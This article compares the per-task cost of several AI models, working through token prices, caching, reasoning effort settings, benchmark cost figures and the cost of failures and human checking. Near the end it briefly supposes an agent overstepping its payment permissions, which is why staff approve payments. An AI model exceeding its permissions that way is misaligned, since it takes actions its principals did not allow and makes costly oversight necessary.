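In this example, the new Terra costs 58% less than the old one and half as much as Sol, but only because all three models use the same number of tokens. If Terra needs 4,000 output tokens where Sol needs 2,000, its cost rises to 4.4 cents and the saving over Sol falls from 50% to 35%. Terra would cost as much as Sol if it used 8,800 output tokens, more than four times as many as Sol.

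An agent can lose the saving faster than that, because extra output often comes from extra steps, and the agent rereads the record of the job so far at each step. If Terra also read the 80,000 cached tokens twice, the job would cost 4.8 cents and the saving would be 29%.

Good caching can save more than switching to a cheaper model. The same job costs 11 cents on Terra with nothing in the cache, but 6.8 cents on Sol with the cache working. OpenAI's cheaper cache storage lasts only 30 minutes, so if an agent waits an hour for a manager's approval, the customer may have to pay the full input price for its whole history when it resumes.

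Some charges don't depend on token use. *GPT-6.1 Terra API Pricing & Speed* lists a fee of one cent per web search, almost a third of the cost of the example job. With three searches, the job would cost 6.4 cents on Terra. If Sol's users pay the same fee, it would cost 9.8 cents on Sol, and the saving from using Terra would again be 35%.

Very long prompts can wipe out Terra's price advantage over Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which normally costs twice as much per token. OpenAI's surcharge starts at 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges its standard rates up to a million. Aleinikov calculated that with 400,000 tokens of context, a step costs almost the same on Terra as on Sonnet, and costs about twice as much on Sol.

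### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis measured how many tokens each model used. At max effort, a task cost $0.40 on GPT-6.1 Terra, $1.40 on GPT-5.6 Terra and $0.72 on GPT-6.1 Sol. All three figures come from version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, so they are directly comparable.

The new Terra cost 71% less to run than the old one, far more than the advertised 50% cut. Much of the difference comes from the larger cuts to the output and cached input rates, which fell by 58% and 75% respectively. The new Terra probably also used fewer tokens on its tasks. If both models had used the same tokens, cached input would have had to make up nearly four-fifths of the old bill to produce a 71% saving, but it made up a fifth in the worked example.

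OpenAI reports a similar result from its own tests, in which the new Terra cost about a third as much as the old one on Agents' Last Exam at medium effort. A customer who switches can reasonably expect to save more than half.

Terra cost $0.40 per task and Sol cost $0.72, a saving of 44%. Each of Terra's rates is half of Sol's, but the saving is less than half because Terra used more tokens. At Sol's rates, Terra's tokens would have cost $0.80 per task, so Terra used about 11% more tokens than Sol, weighted by price. Because the published costs are rounded to the nearest cent, the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 13%.

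That seems to contradict the summary of Aleinikov's article, which says Terra "used twice Sol's tokens". But the article's figures, 130 million tokens for Terra and 67 million for Sol, cover only output. If both models had processed the same amount of input, and output had made up about 12% of Sol's bill, nearly doubling the output would have raised the total by 11%.

Output was probably a larger share of the bill than that. GPT-6 Astra's 27,000 output tokens per task cost $1.35, or 41% of its total cost per task on the same version of the index. If Sol's share was close to that, Terra must have saved tokens elsewhere, perhaps by taking fewer steps and rereading less.

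The way Artificial Analysis calculates the average could also explain part of the gap. It divides the cost of each evaluation by the number of tasks, then weights the result by the evaluation's share of the index. Suppose Terra writes an extra 15 million tokens, which cost $75. Under version 5's weights, they add less than half a cent to the cost per task if spread over the 3,000 factual questions of AA-Omniscience, but 12 cents if spread over the 91 business projects of AA-Briefcase. The extra tokens that doubled Terra's total output could have gone mostly to short questions that barely affect the average.

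Judging a model's cost by its output tokens alone can be misleading. Artificial Analysis reported in September that GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, which it replaced, but cost 31% less per task. The only price that had changed was the one for cached input.

Terra's cost advantage over Sol was much smaller on version 5 of the index, where Terra cost $0.96 per task and Sol $1.27, a saving of 24%. Weighted by price, Terra used 51% more tokens than Sol on the new set of tasks, compared with 11% more on the old set. Version 5 gives more weight to long, difficult work, and Terra seems to need more attempts or more reasoning than Sol to finish it. A buyer with short, simple jobs will probably save closer to half, while one with long coding projects may save a quarter or less.

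Even that saving largely disappeared within three weeks of Terra's launch for buyers who use maximum effort. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol at the same token prices as GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis gave it 57 points and put its cost per task at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's, which is roughly $0.94. The new Sol therefore cost about as much per task as Terra, although its token prices were twice Terra's.

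Google's models showed the same pattern that month. Gemini 4 Neon's standard token price was a quarter lower than Carbon's, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Neon cost only about 17% less per task.

### Reasoning effort and the frontier

Both models' costs depend heavily on reasoning effort. The $0.40 and $0.72 figures are for max, the most expensive setting, which many customers will never use. Medium is the default on both Terra and Sol.

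When Artificial Analysis tested the new Terra, only its low and medium settings were on the cost-performance frontier. At high, xhigh and max, a buyer could get at least as good a score from another model for the same money or less. This was still an improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra, which had no setting on the frontier in July.

The likely reason is that extra effort has diminishing returns. A model that already solves the easy tasks at medium effort spends the additional tokens on difficult ones and often still fails them, so its cost keeps rising while its score improves slowly. A stronger model can solve some of those tasks without much extra reasoning, so at some point it becomes better value despite its higher token price.

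Sol was almost certainly the stronger model that pushed Terra's upper settings off the frontier. GPT-6 Luna can't have been, because its best score was 38 and Terra scored 48 at max effort. Sol scored from about 42 at its weakest setting to 52 at its strongest, and Artificial Analysis had found in September that all of those settings were on the frontier.

A buyer who finds Terra inadequate at medium effort should therefore try Sol at low or medium effort before raising Terra's effort level. The release of GPT-6.2 Sol strengthens this advice. The main exception is reading screens or technical drawings, which the index hardly tests. Terra at high effort may still be the better choice for those tasks.

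Paying for more effort can make results worse. On the coding-agent tests, GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points higher at xhigh effort than at max.

Default settings can also distort comparisons between companies' models. According to Aleinikov, Sonnet 5.5 defaults to high effort on Anthropic's API. A developer who tries both models without changing any settings is comparing Terra at medium effort with Sonnet at high, and will probably overestimate the differences in cost and quality. Terra is also the only one of the three models Aleinikov covers that lets developers turn reasoning off. For a job such as copying a supplier's name into a form, doing so may save more than switching to a cheaper model.

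Friar made much the same point in her July post for OpenAI, advising customers to think less about which model to use for each task and more about how much intelligence the result requires.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5

In its boldest claim about cost, OpenAI said Terra was about nine times cheaper per task than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, based on Agents' Last Exam with Terra at max effort. It attributed the difference to Terra being more than three times as "token efficient" and costing a quarter as much per token.

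Terra costs a quarter as much per token as Opus and used less than a third as many tokens, which would make it more than 12 times cheaper if it saved equally on every type of token. It was nine times cheaper, so when tokens are weighted by price, Opus used about 2.25 times as many as Terra.

The figures are consistent if "token efficient" refers mainly to output. For example, if output made up two-thirds of Opus's bill, and Terra used a third as many output tokens and two-thirds as many input tokens, Terra's price-weighted use would be exactly 2.25 times lower. OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible, and the ninefold figure is the one to use because it already accounts for the mix of tokens.

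Independent measurements support OpenAI's result. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $10.04 per task, about 10.5 times as much as Terra at $0.96. The tasks were different from OpenAI's, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the result clearly did not depend on an unusual benchmark.

The choice of effort setting matters more. At low effort, Opus 5.5 cost about the same per task as Terra at max, but it scored only 35. Terra was among the ten highest-scoring models, so it is the better choice for a customer with about a dollar to spend on each task. However, Terra can't match Opus's full ability at any setting.

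Sonnet 5.5's heavy token use also explains most of Terra's cost advantage over it. Sonnet and Sol have the same list prices, but at max effort on version 4.3, Sonnet generated 420 million output tokens, more than six times as many as Sol, and cost $5.46 per task compared with $0.72 for Sol.

OpenAI compares Terra with Astra by price per token, and Terra's is a tenth of Astra's. The saving per task is still large, but smaller than that. On the Intelligence Index, Astra cost about eight times as much per task as Terra on version 4.3 and six and a half times as much on version 5, even though Terra's cached input costs only a twentieth as much as Astra's.

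### Failed tasks and checking

Cost per task includes the tasks a model gets wrong. Customers usually care about the cost of a correct result, which also depends on how often the model fails and how much it costs to catch the failures.

PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a report for investors, argues that failures matter more than token prices because an agent uses more tokens each time it has to retry. It concludes that the price per token "says almost nothing about what a task costs". That is true when comparing Sonnet with Sol, but too strong for Terra and Sol, where half the price per token produced a 44% saving on one version of the index.

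The new Terra saves even more over the old one when failed attempts are counted. The new model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 50.3%, and the old one's is 21.5%. At those rates, a customer who repeated each job until it worked would need about two attempts on average with the new model and nearly five with the old one. At the prices in the worked example, a successful job would cost 6.8 cents instead of 37 cents, a saving of 82%.

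This calculation overstates the benefit of retrying because it assumes that failures are random. Many tasks fail because they are too hard for the model, and it will keep failing them on every retry. Sending those tasks to a stronger model makes more sense.

Suppose Terra tries every task first and Sol takes over when it fails. If Terra succeeds 80% of the time, the average cost per task on version 4.3 figures is 54 cents, a quarter less than using Sol for everything. On version 5 figures it is $1.21, only about 4% less, and starting with Sol becomes cheaper if Terra's success rate falls below about 76%. These comparisons hold only if software can recognize a failure for free, as it often can with code that has automatic tests.

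In office work, a person may have to check the output, and their time can easily cost more than the model. A clerk paid $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute. In the worked example, choosing Terra over Sol saves 3.4 cents a job, which pays for about four seconds of the clerk's time. If each mistake takes ten minutes to correct, about seven more mistakes per thousand jobs with Terra than with Sol would cancel the saving.

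The same arithmetic is a reason to replace the old Terra. If the new model also makes fewer errors on office documents, a company could save more on corrections than on tokens.

Supervision also costs money. If a company has someone approve every payment in case Terra oversteps its permissions, it will pay for that person's time whichever model it uses, and the lower token price will make little difference to the total.

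These failure rates come from tests, not customers' own work. A company can get a more useful figure by running a few hundred of its own invoices through Terra and Sol, then, for each model, adding the cost of tokens and staff time and dividing by the number of invoices processed correctly.
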